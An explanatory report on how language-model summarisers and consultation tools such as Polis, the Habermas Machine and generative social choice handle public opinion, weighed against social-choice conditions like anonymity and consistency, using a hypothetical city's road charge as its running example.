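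The people who saw themselves as a minority overlapped by less than 10% with those the software had picked out. The software found unusual arguments, for example that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. People who saw themselves as a minority often held quite ordinary views but expressed them with doubt, for example by saying that more data was needed.

These results depend on the accuracy of DeliberationJudge. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, compared with about 0.20 for the next best automated judge. On two new topics, its correlation for representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20. An average over thousands of scores can be accurate even if individual scores are not, but only if the errors don't lean one way. A judge trained mostly on common opinions might underrate how well a summary covers an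 unusual one, and the comparison with random groups would not reveal this.

Even if the gap is real, it doesn't prove that the models break anonymity, because a short text that gave every citizen's opinion equal weight would still spend more words on common opinions than on rare ones. The gap does suggest that a city can't rely on a general summary to find objections like those of the 2,000 disabled residents. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the study, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the exact scores are out of date.

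### Does the order of the comments matter?

The February 2026 version of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tested whether the order of comments affects how well a summary represents the people who wrote them, and found no consistent trend. GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen3 model summarised 500 and then 1,000 comments on each of two questions, and the researchers measured how well the summaries represented the people at each position in the list. Coverage rose and fell without favouring the beginning or the end. However, the paper's abstract keeps the wording of an early version, still on a Stanford University website, which says that models risk "exhibiting bias with respect to the input order". In September 2026, *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cited the study as a demonstration that summaries are sensitive to order.

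This test can't show whether reordering the letters would change the summary. Suppose the city's letters arrive in random order and the model builds its summary around whatever the first letter argues. If that letter supports the road charge, the summary represents supporters well and opponents badly. But supporters are spread throughout the list, so average coverage is about the same at the top, middle and bottom. The test therefore detects no order effect, even though putting an opponent's letter first would reverse which side the summary represents well.

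A direct test would shuffle the same comments several times and compare the resulting summaries. Because a model's output is partly random, the test would also need several summaries of the comments in one fixed order, to check whether reordering changes the summary more than rerunning the model does.

Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, tested the effect of input order, though with news articles instead of citizens' comments. Ma compiled 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised each set in all six orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. On a measure of similarity in meaning, the summaries were closer to whichever article came first. The effect was small to medium, with position explaining 4% to 7% of the variation in scores.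 Measures of shared wording and factual support showed no significant effect.

*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found an even smaller effect. It tested eight Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models on sets of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news articles, and changing which came first usually moved a word-overlap score by less than 0.02. But word overlap is a poor test of a summary's meaning, since "Most residents support the charge" and "Most residents oppose the charge" differ by a single word.

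Order may matter more when similar comments are grouped together. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) used 25 sets of tweets in three varieties of English, associated with African-American, Hispanic and white speakers. The tweets were either mixed or grouped by dialect. According to Ma, grouping them could make the summary favour whichever group came first. Public comments are often grouped too, because members of a campaign tend to write in the same week and officials may file letters by district. The evidence so far suggests that order has modest effects on summaries of a few articles, but it does not show what happens with thousands of comments.

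### Style, dialect and length

*Dialect Diversity in Text Summarization on Twitter* (2020) found that common methods of summarising a collection of posts by selecting some of them often under-represented certain dialects. Readers could at least see which posts were selected. A language model usually rewrites everything in standard English, so readers can't tell from its summary whose views are missing.

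To isolate the effect of style, an experiment has to change how people write while keeping what they say the same. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of how AI systems decide consumer complaints, does this by having a language model rewrite each complaint in plain, formal or simple English, with instructions to preserve every fact, request and degree of certainty. Researchers could test summaries of letters about the road charge in the same way, by putting the supporters' letters into formal English and the opponents' into simple English, then swapping the styles and checking whether the summary changes. None of the studies of opinion summaries described here did this, so whether current models favour eloquent citizens remains unknown.

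DeliberationBank suggests that summaries overlook people who see themselves as a minority partly because these people write with less confidence or clarity. But the study did not vary the tone while keeping the opinion fixed, so something else about their comments may explain the gap.

The length of comments can distort a summary even if the model reads every sentence correctly. *DOCKET* (2026), a test of AI-written comments on proposed US regulations, notes that longer comments contain more claims. If a summariser counts claims instead of people, a resident who lists ten objections to the charge has ten times the influence of one who writes "No, it won't work". The summariser might then report that most of the points raised were against the charge. That would be true, but the council couldn't tell from it how many residents oppose the charge.

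### Copies and campaigns

Repeated comments can lead a summariser to count too many people or too few. Anonymity requires it to count a resident who sends the same letter 50 times as one person and 50 residents who sign the same letter as 50 people, but the text alone may be identical in both cases.

Real consultations contain copies too. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 public comments on a US rule about what shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Some comments came from form-letter campaigns, and the researchers removed the duplicates before choosing 40 comments for close reading. That suited a study of how models interpret different arguments, but in a count of public opinion it would treat everyone who signed the same letter as one person. If 100,000 supporters of the road charge had signed one letter and the software kept a single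 copy, support for the charge would appear to fall from 40% to 33%.

Keeping all the copies also carries risks. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether models treat copied news reports as independent evidence. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, each backed by one or more reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows the share of these claims that each model accepted.

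| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Copies made the two small models much more likely to accept a claim, and telling them that the reports shared a source made no significant difference. With ten copies, however, their acceptance rates fell back to 44% and 50%, so acceptance did not simply rise with the number of copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most capable of the four models, was not significantly more likely to accept a claim when it saw copies, and it accepted none when told that the copies had one source. Differently worded versions were more persuasive than copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted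 every claim that came in three versions, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that all three were rewrites of one story.

*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) also found that models can respond to repeated text as strongly as to a real majority. A model abandoned its correct answer 91.6% of the time when a wrong answer merely reappeared in the prompt, compared with 51.3% when one named speaker gave the same wrong answer. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), telling models to assess the credibility of their sources reduced the influence of repetition more than that of a real majority.

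In these experiments, models answer questions about what is true, but a summariser has to report what people think. How to treat copied claims depends on which of these the city wants to know. A transport planner using the letters as evidence about traffic should treat a claim that 10,000 people copied from one leaflet as roughly one piece of evidence, while a mayor who wants to know how many residents oppose the charge should count all 10,000. A summariser that mixes up the two purposes could exaggerate the evidence or undercount the opponents.

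Language models also make it easy to send many differently worded letters with the same message. Metales and colleagues tried to detect copied news articles with software that compares their wording. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the originals but none of the versions that three language models had rewritten. A campaigner could use the same kind of rewriting to turn one opinion into 50,000 letters. Even an accurate summariser can't satisfy anonymity unless someone has checked how many people sent the letters.

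For now, machine-written comments may differ from human ones in substance. In *DOCKET*, asking a model to write as a member of a particular group changed its stance and style but not the material it used. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% in human comments. Only 0.8% of the models' claims drew on personal experience. *DOCKET* warns that as models get better at sounding like a group, more of their comments may get past filters, even if they don't express that group's concerns.

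### Does a summary show that people disagree?

A summariser could weigh everyone equally and still make the public sound more united than it is. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) studied this with film reviews in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*. For about 40% of the films in their collection, critics openly contradicted each other on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the acting. They compared summarisers that reconcile the reviews while writing with a method that combines the critics' views before writing. In that method, one model records what each critic thought of each aspect, a fixed rule combines the records, and a language model only puts the result into words.

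When the model did everything at once, the results depended on which model was used. GPT-5 and a mid-sized Qwen model reported disagreement reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same instructions. All the models did consistently well with the fixed rule. This rule picks the overall position that disagrees least with the individual reviews, so it belongs to the same family as the median rule.

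This is evidence that the combination step matters and that you can't tell from a model's fluency how it handled that step. It doesn't test the road-charge problem, because a critic can love the acting and hate the plot without being inconsistent.

### Are the claims consistent with each other?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a language model's summary of opinions on linked questions is internally consistent. One could build such a test from the city's table by writing letters for the four groups of residents and comparing the model's summary with the known totals. The test would have to distinguish contradictions in the public's views from contradictions that the model adds. For example, a summary that reports majorities for p, for q and against r is accurate even though the three views are inconsistent, while changing the last to a majority for r would make the summary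 consistent but wrong.

The closest evidence comes from medicine. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) tested ten models on a standard method for judging whether a clinical trial is biased. An assessor answers 22 questions, such as whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. Fixed rules turn the answers into a rating for each of five areas, and the worst rating generally decides the overall verdict. The researchers asked the models for both the answers and the ratings, then checked whether the ratings followed from the answers.

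The models' ratings matched their own answers between 51% and 88% of the time. Small error rates add up over several steps, so a model that is right 88% of the time in each of five areas gets all five right only about 53% of the time, if its mistakes are unrelated. The best model in the study was consistent from beginning to end in 45% of cases. Models can therefore answer each question plausibly and then reach a verdict that doesn't follow from those answers. This kind of error would produce a new contradiction in a summary.

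Models can also misread the logic of a single sentence. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a logic problem is reworded. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of problems in basic propositional logic but only 50% of those with nested negations. Residents write sentences like "I'm not saying the charge wouldn't work". A summariser that misreads one records its author as rejecting q instead of accepting it. If such sentences are more common on one side of the debate, the errors shift the reported majority.

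Neither test used real public comments. Developers have since replaced the best models in both tests, so current error rates are probably lower. Better reasoning would remove only the contradictions that a model itself adds.

### Why simulated citizens are a different matter

Some researchers ask language models to play citizens and discuss an issue among themselves. These simulations generate or change opinions rather than summarise what real people wrote, so their errors don't measure how accurate summaries are. The errors do matter if a city uses a model to guess what residents would say, or would agree on, without asking them.

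*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) recreated 100 real group discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with a real participant's answer. Some people in the real groups never spoke, which made agreement look rarer than it was, so the fairest comparison covers the 45 groups in which everyone took part. In those groups, 51% of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85% of the simulations when the model answered directly and 96% when it reasoned first.

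When Shao replaced the puzzle's well-known cards with unfamiliar ones, 99% of the groups in reasoning mode still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Much of the agreement in reasoning mode didn't come from discussion. With the other participants' messages hidden, 91% of the groups were still unanimous on the original puzzle. The simulated participants were copies of one model and tended to reach the same conclusion on their own.

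*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports a similar problem with a real policy question, whether to resume a construction project. Its simulated participants, based on the survey records of a real panel, reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how those opinions changed. Letting them discuss the issue gave much the same results as having each one think alone.

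*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined whether such groups reason well together on political questions with no correct answer. The study ran 1,980 simulations, each with five simulated participants, on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. It used 11 configurations of models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors. The simulated groups scored about as well as people on a standard measure of respectful, well-justified discussion (2.94 against 2.98 out of 4).

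The simulated groups did worse on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share reasons also share conclusions. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies. Researchers then calculate how strongly each pair's ratings correlate and how strongly their rankings correlate. The index is 1 minus twice the average gap between these two correlations. If every pair had a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.5 on policies, the index would be 0.8. In the human assemblies, the index rose by 0.099 on average. In the simulated groups, it rose by 0.029 when the instructions explicitly called for good deliberation, which was within the margin of error of zero, and it fell on some ethically contested topics.

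The simulated participants also began with only about a third of the human participants' diversity of opinion. People's opinions converged during discussion, while the models' diverged slightly. This looks like the opposite of Shao's result, but Shao gave the simulated participants different starting answers to a puzzle with one solution, whereas Flechtner's started with similar opinions on questions of value. In a small pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner gave the models contrasting personas based on real survey answers. This made their opinions more diverse than people's, but the index did not improve.

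By Flechtner's standard, deliberation is good when people share an understanding of how reasons bear on policies, even if they disagree about the policies. The million residents of the imaginary city already share this understanding, since they all accept that the charge is justified if and only if p and q are true, but their majority judgments still contradict each other.

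## Which trade-offs do tools that vote on or rank statements make?

Some consultation tools rely less on a model to interpret whole letters. Participants vote on short statements or rank drafts, and a fixed rule combines their answers, so an outsider can work out which conditions the tool fails to meet. Polis, the Habermas Machine and generative social choice all work this way but differ in who writes the statements and what the rule counts.

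### Polis: votes on short statements

Polis is an open-source website that dates from 2012. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) reports that people have used it in thousands of conversations tied to policymaking. Its best-known use was in Taiwan, where it informed the rules for Uber.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how it works. An organiser writes a prompt, such as "How should the city deal with traffic?", and can add a few seed statements so that the first visitors have something to vote on. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements of their own for others to vote on. The 2021 version used no language model, only the votes. The software processes them in five steps:

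1. It builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, and records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.
2. It fills each gap with the average vote on that statement, and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
3. It turns the table into a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike stand close together. The technique, principal components analysis, finds the directions in which people differ most.
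4. It divides the people on the map into between two and five opinion groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.
5. It scores each statement by how much support it has in every group.

The score is called group-informed consensus. If A is the number of people in a group who agreed with a statement and N is the number who voted on it, the group's figure is (1 + A)/(2 + N). The added 1 and 2 set the figure to one half when nobody in the group has voted. The software then multiplies the groups' figures together:

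score = (1 + A₁)/(2 + N₁) × (1 + A₂)/(2 + N₂) × …

Suppose 98 people in a large group and 8 in a small one vote on two statements.

| | Agree in the large group | Agree in the small group | Overall support | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement A | 90 of 98 | 0 of 8 | 85% | 0.91 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Statement B | 49 of 98 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

Statement B scores much higher than A, although far more people agree with A. *Group Informed Consensus*, from the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, presents this result as intended, because letting a single small group united against a statement keep its score low protects minorities from the "tyranny of the majority".

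The drawback is that votes have unequal effects. B's score rises by 0.05 if one person in the small group switches from disagreeing to agreeing, but by only 0.005 if someone in the large group does the same. Polis still formally satisfies anonymity, because the groups depend on how people vote. If the bus driver and the professor swap their whole voting records, they also swap groups, and every score stays the same.

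Remesh, a similar platform, usually works with groups that the organisers define in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group. This violates anonymity, since the score can change if members of two groups swap opinions.

### How Polis can endorse a contradiction

Suppose the city runs a Polis conversation about transport, and every resident votes on p, q, r and "the city should not introduce the charge" (not r). The scores depend on what else divides the residents. They might split into two equal groups over cycle lanes, each with the same mix of opinions about the charge, or into the 400,000 who want the charge and the 600,000 who don't.

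| Statement | Support in the city | Score if the groups divide over cycle lanes | Score if the groups divide over the charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p (serious harm) | 60% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| q (charge would work) | 60% | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| not r (don't introduce it) | 60% | 0.36 | 0 |
| r (introduce it) | 40% | 0.16 | 0 |

In the first case, p, q and not r share the top score, so a list of the city's best common ground would contain the familiar contradiction. In the second, the list would contain the two reasons for the charge but nothing about the charge itself, which the larger group unanimously rejects.

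The score of not r falls from 0.36 to 0 between the two cases, although nobody changes their vote on it. The score depends on how people are grouped, and votes on cycle lanes helped to determine the groups. Polis therefore violates independence, as the premise-based procedure and the median rule do, but unlike them it doesn't ensure a consistent result.

The makers are fairly open about both points. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. Small and colleagues say that Polis assumes no relationships between statements, except that people's votes on them can be compared. They describe its output as a map of opinion for use in later stages of decision-making. The contradiction does harm only if an official reports the top three statements as the public's view.

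A consensus threshold above two-thirds rules out a contradiction between p, q and not r only if the same people vote on all three. The Computational Democracy Project expects the score to favour statements with 70% to 80% support in every group, which is above that threshold, but different people see different statements in a Polis conversation. So 70% of one set of voters could accept p, 70% of another could accept q and 70% of a third could reject r.

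### What participants see on Polis

Polis's makers want to shift agenda-setting power from organisers to participants. Participants write most of the statements, but organisers choose the prompt and the seed statements, and they can remove what others submit. In the Taiwanese conversation about Uber, close to 2,000 people took part and about 100 of them submitted nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive. After people who cast fewer than seven votes were also excluded, 98 statements and 1,238 participants remained. Small and colleagues acknowledge that moderation can introduce bias and that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators".

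The software also decides who sees what. It draws the next statement at random, but with unequal chances. The weight of a statement is

[share who agree × (1 − share who pass) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

where N is the number of votes so far and E measures how much the statement helps to place people on the map. The last factor gives new statements a chance. It is 9 for a statement without votes and about 1 for one with 50, so after squaring, the new statement is about 80 times as likely to appear, other things being equal. The first factor favours popular statements. In the city, p has 60% support and r has 40%, so p would appear 2.25 times as often as r if they were otherwise alike. Residents would vote more on the reasons for the charge than on the charge. Despite the boost for new statements, early ones still collect more votes, as Small and colleagues admit.

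Missing votes cause a different problem. Suppose a resident has agreed with p and q but has not seen r. The link between the three statements suggests she would agree with r too, but Polis gives her the city's average vote on r, which is −0.2, a slight disagreement. This doesn't affect the scores, which count only real votes, but it does affect her place on the map, which determines her group. Small and colleagues call their treatment of missing votes "somewhat ad hoc".

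*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis and Remesh for relying on a single division into groups. It also shows that when groups differ in size, Polis's score can be higher for a statement with less even support. In an example with 100 voters in groups of 70 and 30, 60 voters approve a statement. If 60% of each group approves, the score is 0.36 (ignoring the added 1 and 2). If 30 people in each group approve, the score rises to 0.43, although support in the large group falls to 43%.

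Their alternative, pairwise disagreement, doesn't use fixed groups. For every pair of people who approve a statement, it measures how often the two disagree on other statements, then adds up the results. A statement scores well if many people who otherwise disagree approve it. In tests on French election data and a Polis conversation about Seattle's minimum wage, this score was much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's. But it doesn't remove the contradiction. In a conversation with only three statements, p, q and not-r, each scores 0.21 in the city. The charge itself would score zero, because its supporters agree about everything.

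Critics also question the idea of democracy behind such software. *Computing Consensus* (2026), a study in linguistic anthropology, argues that technologists who say they can save democracy are producing a particular idea of what it is. In Polis, that idea favours statements that people can judge one at a time and that opposing groups can share.

### The Habermas Machine: drafts and predicted rankings

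Participants on Polis write the statements they vote on. With the Habermas Machine, a language model does the drafting. A small group considers a question such as "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", and the process has six steps:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion of between 10 and 200 words.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
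4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best drafts.
5. The participants rank these drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. They write critiques of the winner, the models produce revised drafts in the same way, and the participants rank those too.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. If the majorities form a cycle, it gives priority to the stronger majorities. The tool's designers chose it partly because nearly identical drafts don't split the vote. It treats every ranking equally, but Arrow's theorem applies to it, so whether one draft beats another can depend on where people rank a third.

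In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the machine with 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of five. In one experiment, a randomly chosen member of each of 75 groups acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for popular statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals and wrote slightly shorter statements, but the machine's statements still won more agreement after the researchers allowed for length.

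Between 64% and 68% of participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original. In a separate experiment, groups ranked revisions that used their critiques above machine revisions made without them. Discussion through the machine also moved groups towards agreement, widening the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question by about eight percentage points. The gap didn't change when participants only read each other's opinions.

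The researchers also measured how much weight minorities received. They used a program that represents the meaning of a text as numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a scale from disagreement to agreement. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, equal to their share. In the revised statements, their weight rose to 0.36, so each member of the minority counted for about 1.4 times as much as each member of the majority. Tessler and colleagues regard this as protection for dissenters, but it also departs from equal weight. The scale covers only the answer to the main question, so it doesn't measure whether the statements reflected people's reasons fairly.

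A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results. The study used versions of Chinchilla, which is several generations out of date, so the margin over human mediators is weak evidence of how current systems would perform. The design matters more for the city.

### What happens to linked questions

The groups in the study discussed three questions one after another in an hour, and the machine wrote a statement for each. The questions in the virtual assembly covered subjects as different as Brexit, childcare and prisons, so contradictions between the answers were unlikely.

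With the road charge, however, the machine's statements could repeat the city's contradiction if it takes the three questions separately. Suppose a group of five mirrors the city. Two people accept all three propositions, one accepts only p, one accepts only q, and one accepts none. Three people then favour p, three favour q, and three oppose the charge. Taking the questions separately preserves something close to independence, since the answer on r depends only on what people wrote about r, but it does not guarantee consistency.

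The city could ask one broad question and let the model draft a position on all three claims, but the voting rule would still not prevent a contradiction. Suppose each person prefers the draft that matches more of their own three answers. The table shows the number of matches.

| Draft | Two people who accept everything | Person who accepts only p | Person who accepts only q | Person who accepts nothing |
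| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept p, q and r | 3 each | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Accept only p | 1 each | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Accept only q | 1 each | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Accept nothing | 0 each | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Accept p and q, reject r | 2 each | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The last draft is the contradictory one, and it beats every other draft in a head-to-head vote. It wins by three votes to two against each of the first three drafts, and by two to one against "accept nothing", with two people indifferent. It matches nobody's own view, but it is a decent compromise for almost everyone. The Schulze method always elects a draft that beats all the others, so it elects the contradictory draft if the model writes it.

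If the model drafts only the four consistent positions, "accept only p" and "accept only q" tie for first place, and the charge fails. Consistency therefore depends on the drafting rather than the voting. Real participants might notice the contradiction in an inconsistent draft and rank it last, and a model trained on their rankings might learn to predict this. But fluent wording could hide the contradiction, as in "We share a concern about pollution and recognise that charges can reduce traffic, but we do not support a charge in our city." Outside raters in the 2024 study judged the machine's statements less illogical than the human mediators', but each statement answered a single question.

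### Critics of the Habermas Machine and its makers' replies

Some critics object to the aim of agreement itself. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that the machine overvalues agreement, confines people to private exchanges with software, and reduces their part in politics to writing and rating opinions. In CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, similarly argues that people who never talk to each other are not deliberating, and that the study did not measure whether they came to trust or respect each other. Sætra also worries that people will see the machine as neutral and stop questioning what it writes.

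In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) respond to several of these concerns. They accept that private exchanges with a machine may build less trust and empathy, but say participants may feel freer to say what they think, and many reported in surveys that they had learned about other viewpoints. They consider it an open empirical question whether good proposals also require personal contact. They add that common ground can take the form "we agree on X but disagree about Y", and that people remain free to reject what the machine proposes.

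That reply works well for the road charge. All five people in the small group could endorse a statement that the charge is justified only if pollution does serious harm and a charge would cut traffic. The statement they endorse would also list who doubts which claim. Like the descriptive summary of the million letters, it would be consistent but leave the decision to somebody else.

The drafting is harder to defend. Blair and Larson (2025) point out in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that a fair vote among drafts doesn't make the drafts fair, and that the model gains a new kind of control over the agenda by writing them. Tessler and colleagues concede in their later essay that the machine had no special mechanism to make its drafts diverse or representative, beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They also note that the second model's predictions may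 be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. These people's simulated votes would then be less likely to reflect their views, even though the voting rule counts everyone equally.

Scale is another problem, because the 2024 study tested groups of no more than five. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. People could inspect the statements at each level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

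But if each level simply followed its majority, six people could decide the result at a table of ten, six tables could decide a cluster's result, and six clusters could decide the overall result. That means 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 1,000 residents could prevail. With a million people and six levels, 46,656 people, less than 5%, would be enough. The machine gives minorities some weight, so it would not follow majorities this strictly, and random assignment makes it unlikely that a small minority would get the very favourable seating it would need. Still, the scheme does not guarantee anonymity, because two residents at different tables could change the outcome by swapping opinions.

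### Generative social choice: several statements instead of one

Polis and the Habermas Machine are both designed to find common ground. The method in *Generative Social Choice* is instead meant to produce a slate, or short list, of statements that together represent the whole range of opinion. With five statements and a million residents, each statement stands for 200,000 people.

The method promises a form of proportional representation called balanced justified representation. Let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. The slate must assign about n/k people to each statement so that no group has a justified complaint. A group has a justified complaint if three things are true:

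- it has at least n/k members
- some possible statement, on the slate or not, would satisfy all of them to at least a certain level
- every one of them has an assigned statement that falls short of that level.

To find such a slate, the algorithm sends a language model two types of query. In a discriminative query, the model estimates how well a given statement would suit a given person. In a generative query, it writes a new statement to suit a certain number of people in a group as well as possible, judged by the least satisfied among them. The algorithm uses a generative query to get a statement for n/k people, adds it to the slate, sets aside the n/k people it suits best, and repeats with everyone else.

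In the city, a slate of five statements would work perfectly if the model answered every query correctly. Two statements would support the charge, each on behalf of 200,000 people. Of the other three, one would accept only p, one would accept only q, and one would accept nothing. Every resident would have a statement that matched all three of their answers.

The slate would contain both "introduce the charge" and "don't introduce it", so the method gives up a single collective judgment. Its makers say they do not look for a single statement that builds consensus across the entire group. A mayor who has to decide on the charge still has to find a way to choose between the statements.

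With a smaller slate, individual statements can contradict themselves again. If there are only two statements, each has to suit 500,000 people, and no group with identical views is that large. Suppose, as before, that residents judge a statement by how many of its three answers they share, and that the model may propose any combination of answers. The algorithm would then always include at least one self-contradictory statement, because such statements are the best compromises between people with different views. The city could prevent this by allowing only consistent statements, but they would match some residents' views less well.

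The proportionality guarantee also does not cover small minorities. The city's 2,000 disabled residents make up 0.2% of its population, so they would be guaranteed a statement of their own only on a slate of at least 500.

### From the pilot to later versions

In a pilot, 100 people in the United States wrote about abortion policy, and the algorithm produced five statements. The researchers then recruited another 100 people and matched 20 to each statement. In this second group, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the guarantee, which also requires that no other possible statement would have represented a large enough group better.

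The proof assumes that the model answers every query perfectly and reads everyone's opinions at once to write a statement. The researchers prove that no algorithm can avoid such long queries without either making assumptions about people's preferences or using an impractically large number of queries. If preferences have enough structure, the model can read the opinions of random samples of people instead of everyone's.

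Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia relaxed some of these assumptions in a 2025 sequel to *Generative Social Choice*. Organisers now set a total number of words rather than a number of statements, and if x% of people share a view, they are entitled to about x% of the words. The proofs allow for errors in the model's answers. The researchers built a working version, PROSE, on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and tested it on drug reviews and a Polis conversation from Bowling Green. In the Bowling Green test, a language model, rather than the participants, judged how well the statements suited each person. It rated PROSE's statements above those of four alternatives, one of which simply asked GPT-4o for a slate.

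Flexible statement lengths help medium-sized groups more than tiny ones. In a 100-word slate for the city, the 200,000 people who accept only p could claim 20 words. The 2,000 disabled residents could claim only a fifth of a word, so the slate would have to be 7,500 words long for them to get a 15-word sentence.

Blair and Larson's method considers fairness at the level of single tokens (words or parts of words). A language model stands in for each participant and gives a probability for each possible next token. One version searches for the statement that is best for the participant it suits least. In their tests, this version served the worst-off participant better than the Habermas Machine did. But this criterion ignores how many people hold each view, so a view that one citizen holds has as much influence on the result as a view that 999,999 hold.

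Their other version writes text at random, with probabilities that guarantee every group influence in proportion to its size. For example, a group that makes up 30% of the people could not do better by taking 30% of the probability and using it to favour statements it chose. Like drawing one resident by lot, this is fair only before the draw, and the resulting text may still favour one group. Neither version checks whether the finished text contradicts itself.

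In the most recent successor, *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation*, Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues (2026) study chatbots that consult simulated people, rather than real participants, before answering a contentious question. They prove that a small selection, perhaps ten out of 1,000 simulated people, can approximately represent the views of millions if the simulations are accurate and people's preferences have a certain structure. They leave open how a chatbot should combine the selected views into one answer, which is the step where a contradiction between p, q and r would appear.

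### The three designs against the conditions

| | Polis | Habermas Machine | Generative social choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the statements | Participants, with seed statements from organisers | A language model | A language model |
| What the rule counts | Votes on each statement, group by group | Predicted rankings of drafts, then real ones | Predicted agreement with possible statements |
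| Universal domain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | No: p, q and not r can all score highest | No: answers to separate questions can clash, and a contradictory draft can win | No: statements on the slate can contradict each other |
| Completeness | No: it gives scores rather than verdicts | No: a statement may leave the question open | No: it gives no single view |
| Anonymity | Yes, but votes in small groups have more effect | Yes in the voting rule, but not in the proposed system of tables | Yes, if the model predicts equally well for everyone |
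| Independence | No: votes on other statements shape the groups | Roughly, if it handles questions separately | No: it represents whole positions |
| What the makers say | The output is a map of opinion, and scores depend on the groups | Statements are proposals for people to accept or reject | The aim is to represent distinct opinions, not to find one consensus |

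## How can the choice and order of propositions decide the result?

Whoever writes the statements that people vote on or rank can influence the result without changing anyone's mind. The city's answer on the road charge depends on which propositions it considers, the order in which it considers them, and how many times it counts each one.

### Which questions to ask

The city rejects the charge if it votes on r alone, but adopts it if it votes on p and q and infers r from the results. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) describes how a chair could exploit this kind of difference. A central bank's board decides by majority vote what it believes about the economy. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise, but knows that most members disagree. So the chair takes that question off the agenda and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether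 growth would raise prices.

| Proposition | First member | Second member | Third member | Board's majority view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices will rise | accepts | rejects | rejects | **reject** |
| The economy will grow | accepts | rejects | accepts | **accept** |
| If it grows, prices will rise | accepts | accepts | rejects | **accept** |

Both new propositions pass two to one, and together they imply that prices will rise. This commits the board to a view that two of its three members reject, although the chair has neither lied nor pressed anyone to vote differently.

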